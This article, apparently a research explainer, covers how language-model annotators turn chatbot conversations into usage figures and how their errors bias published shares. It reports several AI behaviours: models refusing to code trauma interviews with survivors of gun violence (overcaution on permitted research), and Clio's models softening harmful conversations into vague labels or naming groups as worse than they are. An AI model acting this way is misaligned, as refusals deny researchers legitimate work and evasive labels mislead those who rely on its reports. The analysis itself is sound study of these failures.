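# Known biases of language models that sort chatbot conversations into categories

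## How a language model turns conversations into usage figures, and how its errors change them

Companies that run chatbots publish figures on how people use them, such as what percentage of messages are requests for help with writing or programming, and how many people come for company. A language model, not a person, assigns each conversation to a category from a list, and software adds up the results. The model is called the annotator, the general term for whoever assigns labels to data. The list is the taxonomy, the category a conversation receives is its usage label, and the percentage of conversations in a category is that category's share.

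*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reported that 1.9% of messages to ChatGPT concerned relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% were games and role play. An earlier ranking, compiled by hand from Reddit, Quora and online articles, had put therapy and companionship first. That ranking probably rested on a skewed sample, as Chatterji and colleagues argue. But the small percentages come from a language model's labels, and labeling mistakes can make a small category look smaller or larger than it is.

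### One conversation, step by step

In an invented conversation, a man asks a chatbot to soften a text message to his brother after a quarrel, and it does. He then writes that the two have hardly spoken since their mother died and that he has nobody else to tell. In his last message he asks the chatbot to keep him company for a while.

The company draws a sample of conversations before any are labelled. Chatterji and colleagues drew about 1.1 million conversations and then picked one message from each. The man's conversation counts as help with personal writing if they pick his first message, but as something else if they pick his last. They also left out minors, users who had opted out of model training, deleted conversations and banned accounts. Excluding banned accounts presumably removes some of the worst misuse from the sample.

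Software then removes names and other personal details. In some pipelines, a model next writes a short summary of the conversation, and all later steps use the summary instead. Clio, a system built by Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models), works this way, and it groups similar summaries into categories instead of starting from a fixed list. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, say that the model may invent details, misread slang or miss sarcasm when it writes the summary. An accurate summary can also leave out something important. "User wants help with a message to a relative" correctly describes the man's conversation but omits his loneliness.

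The annotator, a small OpenAI model called GPT-5-mini, then receives a prompt. The prompt for ChatGPT topics lists 24 categories with a one-line description of each, gives examples, and requires exactly one category name in reply. It includes "other" for a clear request that fits no other category and "unclear" for a message whose purpose is hard to tell. The annotator also receives the sampled message and up to ten earlier ones, each cut off at 5,000 characters.

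The model could put the man's last message under greetings and chitchat, or under relationships and personal reflection, where the prompt's examples include "My wife is mad at me, and I don't know what to do." Games and role play is also possible, since its examples include a request for an AI girlfriend. The model must choose one category, and the conversation adds one to that category's count only.

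Finally, the company turns counts into percentages. Chatterji and colleagues grouped the 24 categories into seven broad topics and weighted the sample to match the real volume of messages. OpenAI now publishes a continuing series, Signals, which uses the same prompts and adds a little random noise to protect privacy. Its documentation describes the labels as "inferred behavioral categories".

The same prompt can produce different figures. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026) found that the original study put information seeking at 24% of usage by mid-2025, while Signals gives 18.3% for June 2025. The two sources differ in how they sample and average messages, and it is unclear which difference caused the gap.

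### Why a model does the reading

The most obvious reason to use a language model is volume. ChatGPT users were sending 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, and even a sample of a million is far too much for a team of people to read. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) compared language model labelling directly with human review at Pinterest, the image-sharing site, though they labelled posts rather than chats. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, they report that the model had about 100 times the throughput of human review at roughly 5% of the cost per label.

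Privacy and reviewers' welfare also matter, because people tell chatbots things they would not want a stranger to read, and some of what they write is distressing to read all day.

Because the privacy rule bars researchers from reading the messages, they cannot check the labels against them. Chatterji and colleagues therefore tested their annotator on a substitute that many others also use, a public collection of chatbot conversations called WildChat. Its creators offered free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for permission to record and release the chats. *WildChat* (2024) describes a first release of one million conversations with more than 2.5 million turns. Users had to consent twice and needed no account, according to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), and about half the conversations are in English.

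WildChat is probably the best public dataset of its kind, but heavy users dominate it, and it contains many requests for image-generation prompts. A later release of 4.8 million conversations has huge unexplained spikes in traffic, so *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used only conversations from before September 2024. An annotator that does well on WildChat may do better or worse on a company's own traffic.

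### Random error, bias, and a table of mistakes

Some labeling mistakes roughly cancel out. If an annotator files a few recipes under health and about as many health questions under recipes, individual labels are wrong but the two categories' shares hardly change. Sampling also adds random error, which shrinks as the sample grows. If a category's true share is 2%, its share in a random sample of 100,000 messages will usually be within 0.09 percentage points of that, and in a sample of a million, within 0.03.

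Bias is error in a consistent direction. If the annotator regularly files conversations about loneliness under writing help, a sample ten times larger produces the same wrong figures with a narrower margin of error.

To see the direction of the mistakes, researchers compare the labels with a trusted reference, usually labels from people. Suppose they do this for 10,000 conversations, of which 200 are truly about companionship. The result is a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often each true category received each label (the numbers here are invented):

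| | Labelled companionship | Labelled something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly companionship | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Truly something else | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |
| Total | 238 | 9,762 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the fraction of true cases that the annotator finds, here 140 of 200, or 70%. Specificity is the fraction of all other conversations that it correctly excludes, here 9,702 of 9,800, or 99%. The 98 conversations in the lower left are false positives.

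The annotator labels 98.4% of these conversations correctly, but an annotator that never used the companionship label would be correct on about 98%. Kappa corrects for this by subtracting chance agreement from the observed agreement, then dividing by the largest possible improvement over chance. Chance agreement is how often two annotators would agree if each assigned labels at random, at its usual rates. Here it is 95.7%, so kappa is (98.4 − 95.7) / (100 − 95.7), or about 0.63. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

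However, kappa does not show whether a model over-counts or under-counts a category. If the 60 and the 98 in the table were swapped, kappa would still be 0.63, but the over-count of companionship would become an under-count. Judging a published share therefore requires the two rates.

### From error rates to the wrong percentage

The labels in a category come from two places: true cases the annotator found, and other conversations it let in by mistake. So

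reported share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

This formula comes from medical screening. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models and credits Rogan and Gladen (1978) with the classic estimate based on it, which solves the formula for the true share. The formula works for any yes-or-no label, provided the two rates and the share describe the same mix of conversations.

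With the table's numbers, the true share is 2%. The model finds 70% of those conversations, which contributes 0.70 × 2% = 1.4% to the published figure. It also wrongly includes 1% of all other conversations, which adds 0.01 × 98% = 0.98%. The published figure would be 2.38%, which is too high even though the model misses 30% of the conversations that belong in the category.

If specificity rises to 99.8% and everything else stays the same, the found cases still contribute 1.4%, but the false positives add only about 0.2%, and the published figure drops to about 1.6%. The annotator misses the same 60 people in both versions. A reader who knows only that it misses some companionship cases cannot tell whether the published share is too high or too low.

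Dobi and colleagues calculate that the errors cancel out when a category's true share equals the false-positive rate divided by the sum of the false-positive rate and the miss rate. With 70% sensitivity and 99% specificity, that share is 3.2%. The annotator over-counts smaller categories and under-counts larger ones. A category with a true share of 0.1% would appear at about 1.07%, more than ten times its size, while one at 20% would appear at 14.8%.

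Even a low error rate can inflate the measured share of a rare category, because the many conversations outside it can produce false positives. An annotator with no bias toward any category that mislabels 1% of conversations of every kind would report a 2% category as 2.96%. Dobi and colleagues calculate that when a category's true share is 0.1%, about half of the flagged items are false positives even at 99.9% specificity. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts mainly to reduce false positives, and its staff recheck any sudden rise in a rare category before trusting it.

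In a taxonomy with many categories, each false positive in one category is a message that belongs in another. Practical guidance makes up about 29% of ChatGPT messages. If the model mislabeled 1% of those as games and role play, it would add 0.29 percentage points to a category whose published share is 0.4%. False positives in that category cannot exceed 0.4% of all messages, because they are included in the published share, but the role play that the model filed under other categories could exceed that amount.

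The errors also distort trends. If the true share of companionship doubled from 2% to 4%, the annotator in the table would report a rise from 2.38% to 3.76%, an increase of 58%. If the true share fell to zero, the annotator would still report 1%.

A correct total does not prove that the individual labels are correct. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), a study of annotators for social science, reports that a language model called Zephyr put hate speech at 43.0% of a set of tweets, which was exactly the true figure. Zephyr had missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and flagged 23.9% of the benign ones, and the two errors happened to cancel. In a collection where 5% of tweets were hateful, the same error rates would produce a reported share of about 26%. Zephyr's error rates on tweets can't be assumed to hold for chatbot conversations, but errors can cancel there too.

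### What might push the labels one way

Error rates also vary between annotators. Dobi and colleagues compared models with a single human reviewer in one Pinterest policy area. Claude Opus 4.6's detection rate for violations was 14 percentage points lower than the reviewer's, and its false-positive rate was 2.7 points lower. Gemini 3.1 Pro's detection rate was 4 points higher than the reviewer's, and its false-positive rate was 3.3 points higher. A company's choice of model can therefore raise or lower the measured share of a category.

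Researchers suspect four more specific biases in usage labelling. A model trained to avoid sexual, violent or illicit material may refuse to label it, or may sanitize it by returning a label or summary more innocent than the text. A model may also have a label prior, which is a tendency to favour certain labels, often common or harmless ones, regardless of what the conversation contains. Its answers may change when someone rewords the prompt without meaning to change the categories. Finally, it may judge conversations involving models from its own family too leniently. This matters because labelling by a model from the same family is standard practice. For example, GPT-5-mini labels ChatGPT messages, and Anthropic (2026), in its January Economic Index report, measured how often Claude succeeded at users' tasks by asking Claude about the transcripts.

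The taxonomy can distort a figure even when the model labels every conversation correctly. None of the 24 ChatGPT categories is called companionship, so a perfect annotator would split companionship conversations among personal reflection, chitchat and role play. There is also no category for sexual material, so "write fiction" is the correct label for a sexually explicit story.

Usage figures depend as much on the rules for counting as on the model's errors. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, a study of ChatGPT conversations shared by a panel of Americans, reports that 10.2% of conversations are mainly about health when a model must choose one main subject from a list of 28. The figure is 22% when a classifier checks every conversation for health and emotional support counts as health. Most of that gap could remain even if neither the model nor the classifier made mistakes, because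 the two figures measure different things.

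## Anthropic's Clio: vaguer labels for harmful conversations

An annotator with a fixed list of categories can soften a label only by picking a more innocent category. In Clio, Claude models write the category titles themselves, so they can also soften a label by wording it vaguely. For example, "Answer chemistry questions" accurately describes a conversation about cooking methamphetamine. A reviewer checking for mistakes might well accept that label, but a reader looking for drug manufacture in the results would not find the conversation.

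When Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio in 2024, it was less accurate on harmful conversations than on ordinary ones, and they suspected that Claude's evasiveness was part of the reason. Their tests cannot show how much the evasiveness contributed. There is also decent evidence of the opposite problem, where titles make conversations sound worse than they are.

### From conversation to title

Clio begins with Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap Anthropic model. Haiku reads each conversation and answers a question about it in at most two sentences, usually what the user's overall request is. It must leave out all proper nouns, including names and places. One WildChat user typed "how can solve gpu consume when use trainer.train for finetuning llm". The summary, which is clearer than the original, describes a request for code or guidance on reducing GPU consumption while fine-tuning a large language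 model.

Haiku may soften an ugly request by describing it in milder words. The privacy rule can also soften it by removing detail, whatever words Haiku would have used. A request to write propaganda for a particular terrorist group becomes, at best, a request to write propaganda for a terrorist group.

The embedding model all-mpnet-base-v2 then converts each summary into 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. The standard k-means algorithm sorts the summaries into a preset number of groups. It assigns each summary to the group whose average is closest, recalculates the averages, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Anthropic keeps the number of groups secret, because abusers could use it to work out how much coordinated traffic they could send before it formed its own group.

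These steps use only the summary, so if Haiku describes a phishing email as a business email, they group it with business emails, and no later step can correct the mistake. Clio also assigns every summary to a group, so an unusual request goes into whichever group is nearest.

A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, names each group. It receives 50 random summaries from the group and 50 from just outside it, for contrast, and writes a two-sentence description and a title of at most ten words. The title should fit most of the group's summaries. If 4% of a group's conversations are harmful, about two of its 50 sampled summaries will describe them, and a title that fits the group will leave them out.

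Sonnet then builds a hierarchy from titles and descriptions alone. It proposes broader categories, merges near-duplicates, assigns every group to one category, and renames the categories to match their contents. Each higher level loses some detail, even for harmless conversations. The GPU question and another user's question about metaphysics both ended up under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields".

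Clio also discards groups that come from too few conversations or accounts, which can remove a rare kind of misuse from the results. As a last privacy check, Sonnet rates each title and description from 1 to 5, and Clio drops those that might identify someone. Sonnet could wrongly give low ratings to groups because their content is sexual or distressing, and Clio would then drop them. Tamkin and colleagues apparently anticipated this, because the examples in their prompt give the top privacy score to a description of sexually explicit role-play and to one of suicidal thoughts.

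Vague titles and misplaced conversations cause different problems. If Sonnet gives a group of 500 explicit role-play chats the title "write creative fiction", the chats are still grouped together, and a better title would fix the problem. If Haiku's summaries scatter those chats among the groups for ordinary fiction, a better title wouldn't help because no single group contains them.

### A test with invented conversations

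Tamkin and colleagues needed conversations whose topics they already knew, so they had Claude write them. By hand, they wrote 20 broad ordinary topics, such as financial planning, and 18 broad concerning ones, such as illegal drug manufacturing and dangerous do-it-yourself medical procedures. A "helpful-only" Claude, a version without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, broke each topic into narrower ones. The standard Claude then wrote the users' messages and the replies. This produced 19,476 ordinary conversations and 19,488 concerning ones, spread evenly over 15 languages.

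In the main test, Clio summarized and grouped the conversations as usual, but Claude then matched each group to one of the known topics instead of inventing broader categories. A conversation counted as correctly classified if its group was matched to the conversation's original topic. Clio got 94% right on the ordinary set and 84% on the concerning set, compared with 5% or 6% for random guessing.

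The error rate therefore rose from 6% to 16%. Tamkin and colleagues offer three explanations. Claude may have been evasive when labelling the harmful conversations. It may also have been evasive when writing them, which would make the test data worse. Some of the concerning topics also overlap, such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health practices, so a sensible label could count as a mistake.

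Claude both wrote the test conversations and labelled them, so it is hard to tell whether an error comes from evasive writing or evasive labelling. Suppose the assigned subtopic is making methamphetamine at home. Claude might write a mild user message about how fumes from drug labs affect people's health. Clio would summarize this accurately and file it under a medical topic, but the test would record an error because the answer key lists the conversation as drug manufacturing. The test would record the same error if Claude wrote a blunt request for a recipe and Haiku summarized it as a question about the health effects of chemicals.

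The size of the drop doesn't show what caused it either. If about 11% of the concerning conversations had drifted off their assigned topics, and Clio was 94% accurate on the rest, it would score 84% even if its labels were no more evasive than usual (0.89 × 0.94 ≈ 0.84). If none had drifted, evasive labelling and overlapping topics would have to explain the whole drop.

Using one model family for both jobs could also make the score too high. The conversations Claude will write are probably tamer than the worst of what users write, so the test may not have included the text Haiku is most likely to soften. Tamkin and colleagues don't report having people check whether the invented conversations matched their assigned topics, or using the helpful-only model to write the messages as well as the subtopics, either of which could have helped.

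The 84% figure is also a poor guide to how many harmful conversations Clio files under harmless titles, which readers of a usage report would want to know. All 18 topics in the concerning test were harmful, so there was no innocent category to choose. A summary that turned a drug recipe into a chemistry question would still have to go under one of the 18, probably drug manufacturing. In real traffic, the same summary would be grouped with chemistry homework.

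In a second run, Clio generated its own categories for the same conversations, and some of the titles were blunt. The largest category for conversations about cheating in school was "assist with academic cheating and avoiding detection". Clio put most conversations glorifying violence in categories that Tamkin and colleagues considered reasonable, including ones about extremist, racist and terrorist organizations. In the ordinary set, it put a substantial share of the questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues", so it can evidently be vague about harmless subjects too.

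### What human reviewers found

Tamkin and colleagues also had people check Clio's work on real conversations. They compared a random sample from Claude.ai with conversations that Anthropic's automated safety tools had flagged as potentially harmful.

| Share that reviewers judged accurate | Random conversations | Flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of single conversations | 93% | 98% |
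| Titles of groups | 99% | 96% |
| Titles of broader categories | 95% | 99% |

Flagged conversations did worse than random ones only on group titles. The usual fault was a title too generic about the type of harm, which is the study's most direct observation of softening. But reviewers looked at 100 groups of random conversations and 83 groups of flagged ones, so the difference is between about one bad title in the random groups and about three in the flagged groups.

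The summaries show no sign of softening harmful content. Reviewers found about seven poor summaries among 100 random conversations and two among 100 flagged ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the poor summaries came from long conversations on several topics, where Claude left some requests out. If any of the requests were harmful, it typically kept those and dropped the innocent ones. This could inflate a harmful category if each conversation is supposed to count under its main subject.

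The review was a fairly weak test for vagueness, though. Reviewers judged whether a summary accurately reflected the exchange, and a vague summary can be accurate. The flagged half also contained only conversations that an automated tool had identified as harmful. The tool would have missed most of the subtler cases, where a summary could more easily leave out the harm.

Claude and the reviewers also separately rated how concerning each of the same 200 conversations was, from 1 to 5. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 would mean that both put the conversations in the same order. Tamkin and colleagues chose this measure because they use the scores for comparisons, such as judging where Anthropic's safety classifiers go wrong. A rank correlation doesn't show whether one rater is consistently milder than the other. If the reviewers rated no conversation 1, and Claude rated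 every conversation exactly one point lower than they did, the correlation would still be perfect.

### Instructions against softening

Several instructions in the published prompts seem designed to prevent vague labels. Tamkin and colleagues tell Haiku to "assume neither good nor bad faith" and not to hesitate over harmful or sensitive topics, and one of their example summaries concerns a user who asked how to make anthrax. They give Sonnet similar instructions for naming groups, and offer "Write fantasy sexual roleplay with octopi and monsters" as a better title than "Write erotic content". In the prompts for proposing and merging broader categories, they add that clusters clearly describing harmful behavior are "slightly preferred".

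They also supply the first words of the model's reply, and the model continues from there. Haiku's reply starts with "Sure, the privacy-preserving answer", and for the question about the user's request, the supplied text continues with "The user's overall request for the assistant is to". Refusals usually come in the opening words, so this should prevent most of them, but a model that would otherwise have refused may well give a vague answer instead.

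Asking for specific titles and no assumption of bad faith promotes accuracy, but a preference for harmful titles can overcorrect and make conversations seem more harmful than they are. If a broad category could reasonably be called either "answer computer security questions" or "assist with hacking", the preference favors the second title, which makes any students in that category who asked about security homework look like hackers.

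The human review contains slight evidence of such an effect. The preference appears in the prompts for the broader categories but not in the prompt for naming groups, and flagged conversations got the more accurate titles in the broader categories. The difference is one bad title against about five, so it could be due to chance. Reviewers also judged accuracy, and a title can be accurate for most of a category while overstating how bad its contents are.

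Tamkin and colleagues did not publish a comparison of Clio's results on the same conversations with and without these instructions, although it would have been cheap to run. Without it, nobody outside Anthropic can know whether the instructions removed a bias toward softer labels, left some of it in place, or replaced it with a bias toward labeling conversations as harmful.

### Titles that assume the worst

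Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports the third of these outcomes, at least for some questions. It describes a pilot in which three outside groups put their own questions to Clio, by then renamed Anthropic Insights. The groups came from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and each studied about 250,000 conversations. They could test their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations and check the answers. Some questions that worked well there still produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic.

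Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns researchers that descriptions sometimes "assume the worst" and overstate safety problems. It attributes this to the preference for harmful titles and to Claude's own tendency to name a problem when asked to characterize a conversation. For example, legal guidance can be described as "uncredentialed legal advice", and a correct answer without hedging as "overconfidence". Titles also tend to reflect the most concerning conversations in a group, so they can sound more severe than the group's typical conversation.

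The wording of a question can make this worse. If a researcher asks what went wrong in each conversation and doesn't allow the answer "nothing", Claude will find a fault in every one. In Anthropic's hypothetical example, a researcher asks about users' attitudes to running, and Claude might infer from a request for book recommendations that the user prefers to sit still. Anthropic advises researchers to include an option such as "nothing notable", and not to use these groups to estimate how common a harm is.

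This warning and the reviewers' complaint about generic titles can both be right. A title like "generate inappropriate content" is vague about the kind of harm and may also exaggerate how serious it is. The two findings also concern somewhat different tasks, since the 2024 tests mostly involved identifying what a conversation was about, while the 2026 warning applies most strongly when Claude has to judge someone's behavior. A company using the same system for both tasks could under-report a sensitive topic and over-report bad conduct.

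Anthropic does not quantify the exaggeration or separate the prompt's effect from the model's. Its explanation carries weight because it is the informed judgment of people who have used the system a great deal, but an experiment is still needed to test it.

Anthropic's staff also edit the results before anyone outside sees them. In the pilot, they redacted or removed groups covering 3% to 4.3% of the reviewed conversations in each study. They kept most descriptions of misuse but redacted those that explained how users got around safeguards. Some of the most serious misuse can therefore be described vaguely or left out of the results, even when Claude labelled it correctly.

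### Newer models, fewer published tests

Haiku 3 and Sonnet 3.5 are now old models. Tamkin and colleagues planned from the start to move Clio to newer ones, which may be better at following the instructions, more evasive, or both. Later publications describe checks on the labels, but these provide little evidence about softening.

*Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) used Clio to match conversations to a standard American list of work tasks. A human check found that 86% of the labels were accurate for individual tasks and 95.3% for the broadest groups. The study also matched groups of conversations, rather than single ones, to the list and got similar results for many questions, such as how much different occupations use AI. Both methods start with Claude reading the conversations, so a bias at that stage could affect both in the same way. A list of work tasks is also poorly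 suited to revealing problems with how Clio labels sexual or violent material.

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) describes its measures, such as how often Claude succeeded at users' tasks, as "directionally accurate" compared with outside benchmarks. This gives some support to comparisons between countries or tasks, but less to the size of a share, since an annotator that misses half the conversations in every sensitive category could still rank the categories correctly.

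*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study from the same month, dealt with more sensitive material. It searched about 1.5 million interactions for signs that an AI was weakening people's control over their own beliefs and decisions. To define the categories, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a researcher examples and asked whether each was "none", "mild", "moderate" or "severe", until the model judged the boundaries clear. This at least ties the labels to a person's judgment. The newsletter theslowai reports that the classifiers agreed with human labels more than 95% of the time, but if severe cases are rare, agreement on them could still be low.

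It is often unclear which model labelled the conversations. Anthropic (2025) names Claude models beside most releases of its Economic Index dataset, but an entry such as "Claude 3.7 Sonnet data" may refer to the model that held the conversations rather than the one that labelled them. In its June 2026 usage report, Anthropic (2026) introduced a classifier that sorts Claude's output into more than 30 types, but the main text does not name the labelling model or compare its labels with human ones.

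As of August 2026, Anthropic described Clio's prompts as "substantially the same" as those of 2024, so the preference for harmful titles remains in use with newer models. The company gave its outside researchers an accuracy figure from the 2024 review, in which about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit their group. It told them not to cite that review to support labels for Claude's behavior or users' emotions, because reviewers had checked only topic labels.

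## Refusals when models code accounts of violence

Conversations that Clio gives vague titles are still counted. But when a model refuses to label a conversation, or a filter blocks the request, there is no label to count, and researchers have to decide how to handle the gap. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026) asked two small language models to find the themes in interviews with 21 Black men who had survived gun violence. On average, the models refused 44% of the requests.

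### Interviews with 21 survivors

An anthropologist interviewed the men between 2013 and 2015, after a trauma center near Washington, DC, had admitted them with violent injuries. Each interview lasted about an hour, and the study focused on violence in the community, earlier trauma, retaliation and risky sex. Three people then coded the transcripts by tagging passages with short descriptions such as "substance use". They made up the codes as they read and ended up with 11 main ones.

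Zhu and colleagues gave the same job to two of Meta's open models, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, which they could run on university servers to protect the interviews. The models have 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The researchers split the transcripts into roughly paragraph-length passages, though they also gave the smaller model some whole interviews. They mostly asked for "themes", which worked better than asking for "codes", and varied the prompts and the way they split the text across 118 experiments.

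The refusal rate varied widely, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The models ignored up to 65% of what some of the men had described. The most common stated reason was that the accounts of shootings were too graphic, although the prompts typically told the models to act as an anthropologist analyzing interviews. Some refusals cited content that "promotes or glorifies violence", and others cited sexualization of the survivors.

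The models also often refused passages that contained explicit words or African American English. They almost always refused passages with the n-word, even though the men were not using it as an insult. Many passages about race and sex were refused too. One aim of the original study was to learn whether young men at high risk of violence also take sexual risks, and the refusals removed much of the material on that question.

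The models' stated reasons for refusing are weak evidence of what triggered the refusals. Zhu and colleagues sorted the refusals by keyword, so one containing "gun" counted under guns and one containing "men" counted under gender. But some prompts asked about "the experiences of Black men as gun violence survivors". A refusal that repeated this phrase would count under guns, violence, race and gender, whatever had triggered it. The effect of dialect is also hard to separate from the effect of swearing or violence, since all three can occur in the same passage. A fairer test would give the models the same events retold in standard English.

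The refusals barely showed up in the study's quality measures. In the best run with each model, the first list of themes covered all 11 human codes, and across runs the refusal rate had almost no correlation with the quality scores. But a code counts as covered if the model produces a matching theme for even one passage. If 100 passages mention retaliation and the model refuses 60 of them, retaliation still appears on the list, but a usage figure based on counting those passages would be 60% too low.

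The test for a match was also loose. A program compared the wording of the model's themes with that of the human codes. In the best run with the 8B model, the theme closest to "sexual activity" was "leisure activities", which counted as a match.

The study had small models from 2024 generate their own themes from long interviews. A company would normally give a newer model a fixed taxonomy and much shorter texts, so there is little reason to expect 44% of chatbot conversations to go unlabelled. The study is better evidence that refusals can concentrate on the subjects researchers want to measure.

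### Models that carried on

Chu, Qu and colleagues found in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) that many models keep working when given harmful text. They gave nine models 1,357 harmful texts written by an uncensored model, along with nine harmless tasks such as translating or summarizing them, which produced 12,213 responses per model. They then used OpenAI's moderation tool to judge whether each response was itself harmful.

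On average, 4.3% of Llama 3's responses were harmful, the lowest rate of the nine models. The rate was 35.5% for GPT-5.2, 38.9% for Gemini 3 Pro, 43.8% for Qwen3 and 44.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The average across all nine was 40% for summarizing, which is probably the task closest to labelling.

Chu and colleagues count each harmful response as a failure. They think a model should stop when an otherwise innocent task contains harmful material, as a professional translator should. But in a labelling study, the model has to continue. Training models to stop would probably make them worse at annotating harmful chats, unless the training made an exception for classification.

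The responses counted as harmless were not all refusals, since a summary that left out the harmful details would also count as harmless. The moderation tool agreed with human judgments only about 80% of the time in Chu and colleagues' comparison. None of the nine tasks was classification, and a model that refuses to translate a text might still label it, because a label such as "illegal drugs" is harmless in itself.

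The Llama 3 model in this test was the 8B version, the direct predecessor of one of the two models that Zhu and colleagues used. They had good reasons to choose Llama, but it may be one of the model families most likely to refuse. Newer models do not necessarily refuse more often, since GPT-5.2 produced harmful responses more often than the older GPT-4 Turbo (35.5% compared with 21.7%).

### How often newer models refuse

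Developers publish rates of over-refusal, meaning refusal of harmless requests, in the system cards for new models, and these rates are usually very low. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reported a rate of 0.08% for Claude Opus 4.1 in 2025. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety* reported 0.23% for the later Opus 4.5, with refusals mainly about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. More recently, Anthropic described Opus 5's rate as among the lowest of any recent model, but it also found that Sonnet 5 over-refused more often than its predecessor on coding tasks related to cybersecurity.

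Over-refusal tests use harmless requests, but a model that sorts conversations may have to read a stranger's explicit or criminal conversation and name its topic. A low over-refusal rate is therefore only weak evidence that the model won't refuse to label such conversations.

Filters outside the model can also block a labelling request. According to *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's safety classifiers to trigger on some requests it knew were probably benign, which an older model, Opus 4.8, could then answer instead. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early finding that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no such fallback. That figure covers all sessions, and the fallback rate could be much higher for chats about hacking or pathogens. If a labelling pipeline used the same arrangement, a different model could end up labelling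 many of the most sensitive chats.

Few published studies report how often models refuse to label chat logs, perhaps because researchers often remove the difficult chats first. The public WildChat-4.8M collection leaves out 1.54 million toxic conversations, about a third of the full set, according to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026). *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), which analyzed 100,000 conversations from an earlier WildChat release, first excluded those that the chatbot had refused immediately and those with tags such as "explicit" or "adversarial". A model that labels nearly every chat in a filtered collection like this could still refuse many in a company's real traffic.

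### Refusals as missing data

Refusals are usually not random, which makes them matter more. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on rewriting hateful text in inoffensive words. For almost all the models, the wrongly refused texts were more toxic on average than the collections they came from.

Suppose a company has 10,000 chats, of which 500 are sexual. The annotator refuses 40% of the sexual chats and 1% of the rest, and it correctly labels the chats it doesn't refuse. It therefore refuses 200 sexual chats and 95 others, which leaves 9,705 labelled chats, including 300 sexual ones. If the company drops the refusals, it will publish a share of 300 / 9,705, or 3.1%, when the true share is 5%.

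In general, when the other labels are correct,

reported share = true share × (1 − refusal rate in the category) / (1 − overall refusal rate)

In this example, the published share is 5% × 0.60 / 0.9705, or 3.1%. The bias comes from the difference between the two refusal rates. If the annotator refused 40% of all chats, sexual or not, the company would publish the correct 5%. More than a third of the sexual chats are missing even though the overall refusal rate is under 3%.

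The company knows only that the annotator labelled 300 of the 10,000 chats as sexual and refused 295, not that 200 of the refused chats are sexual. If none of the 295 is sexual, the true share is 300 / 10,000, or 3.0%. If all of them are, it is 595 / 10,000, or 5.95%. The true share is within this range whatever caused the refusals, as long as the other labels are correct. Dropping the refusals assumes that about 3% of the refused chats are sexual, as among the labelled ones, when the share in this example is 68%.

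The range of possible values for a category's true share is always as wide as the overall refusal rate, here 2.95 percentage points. A refusal rate of 0.1% would matter only for very small categories. At the average refusal rate in Zhu and colleagues' interviews, a theme that the model found in 10% of all passages could actually occur in 10% to 54% of them.

Changes in refusal rates can also create false trends. If an update to the annotator cut its refusal rate for sexual chats from 40% to 10%, and nothing else changed, the company's published share would rise from 3.1% to 4.6%. Readers would conclude that sexual use had grown by almost half. Such updates happen. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how Anthropic retrained a classifier to trigger on far fewer harmless biology requests than it did at launch.

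### What to do with the refused chats

The company in the example has four main options. For the third, suppose a second model correctly labels 190 of the 295 refused chats and refuses the other 105, 100 of which are sexual.

| Treatment of the 295 refused chats | Published share of sexual chats (true share 5%) |
|---|---|
| Drop them | 3.1% |
| File them under "other" | 3.0% |
| Retry with a second model and report what is still missing | 4.0% to 5.05% |
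| Report them as refused | 3.0% to 5.95% |

Dropping refusals is easy, and reasonable when there are very few. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had models edit social media posts and dropped the few cases in which a model refused because of offensive content. They disclose this, so readers at least know that the results underrepresent such posts.

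Filing refusals under "other" gives the company a label for every chat, but it is probably the worst choice. It counts every refused chat as not sexual and inflates the "other" category. If 2% of the company's chats belonged in that category, the published figure would be about 4.9%.

Requiring a model to return a category name also makes refusals impossible to tell apart from ordinary mistakes. In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), a study of Bengali social media posts, people marked 46 posts as hateful, and the models on average gave about 37 of them a fallback label such as "No" or "Other". A model that must return exactly one category name, like the one that labels ChatGPT messages, might similarly choose "other" for a chat it would otherwise have refused, and the company would then record no refusals.

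Retrying with another model can recover many of the missing labels. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) did this in a study of whether people leave after a chatbot refuses them, using WildChat and another large collection of chat logs. GPT-5.4-mini was used to judge whether the chatbot's first reply in each conversation was a refusal. OpenAI's content filter blocked some of these requests, so a second model, WildGuard, labelled those conversations. Together the two models covered about 99% of the conversations.

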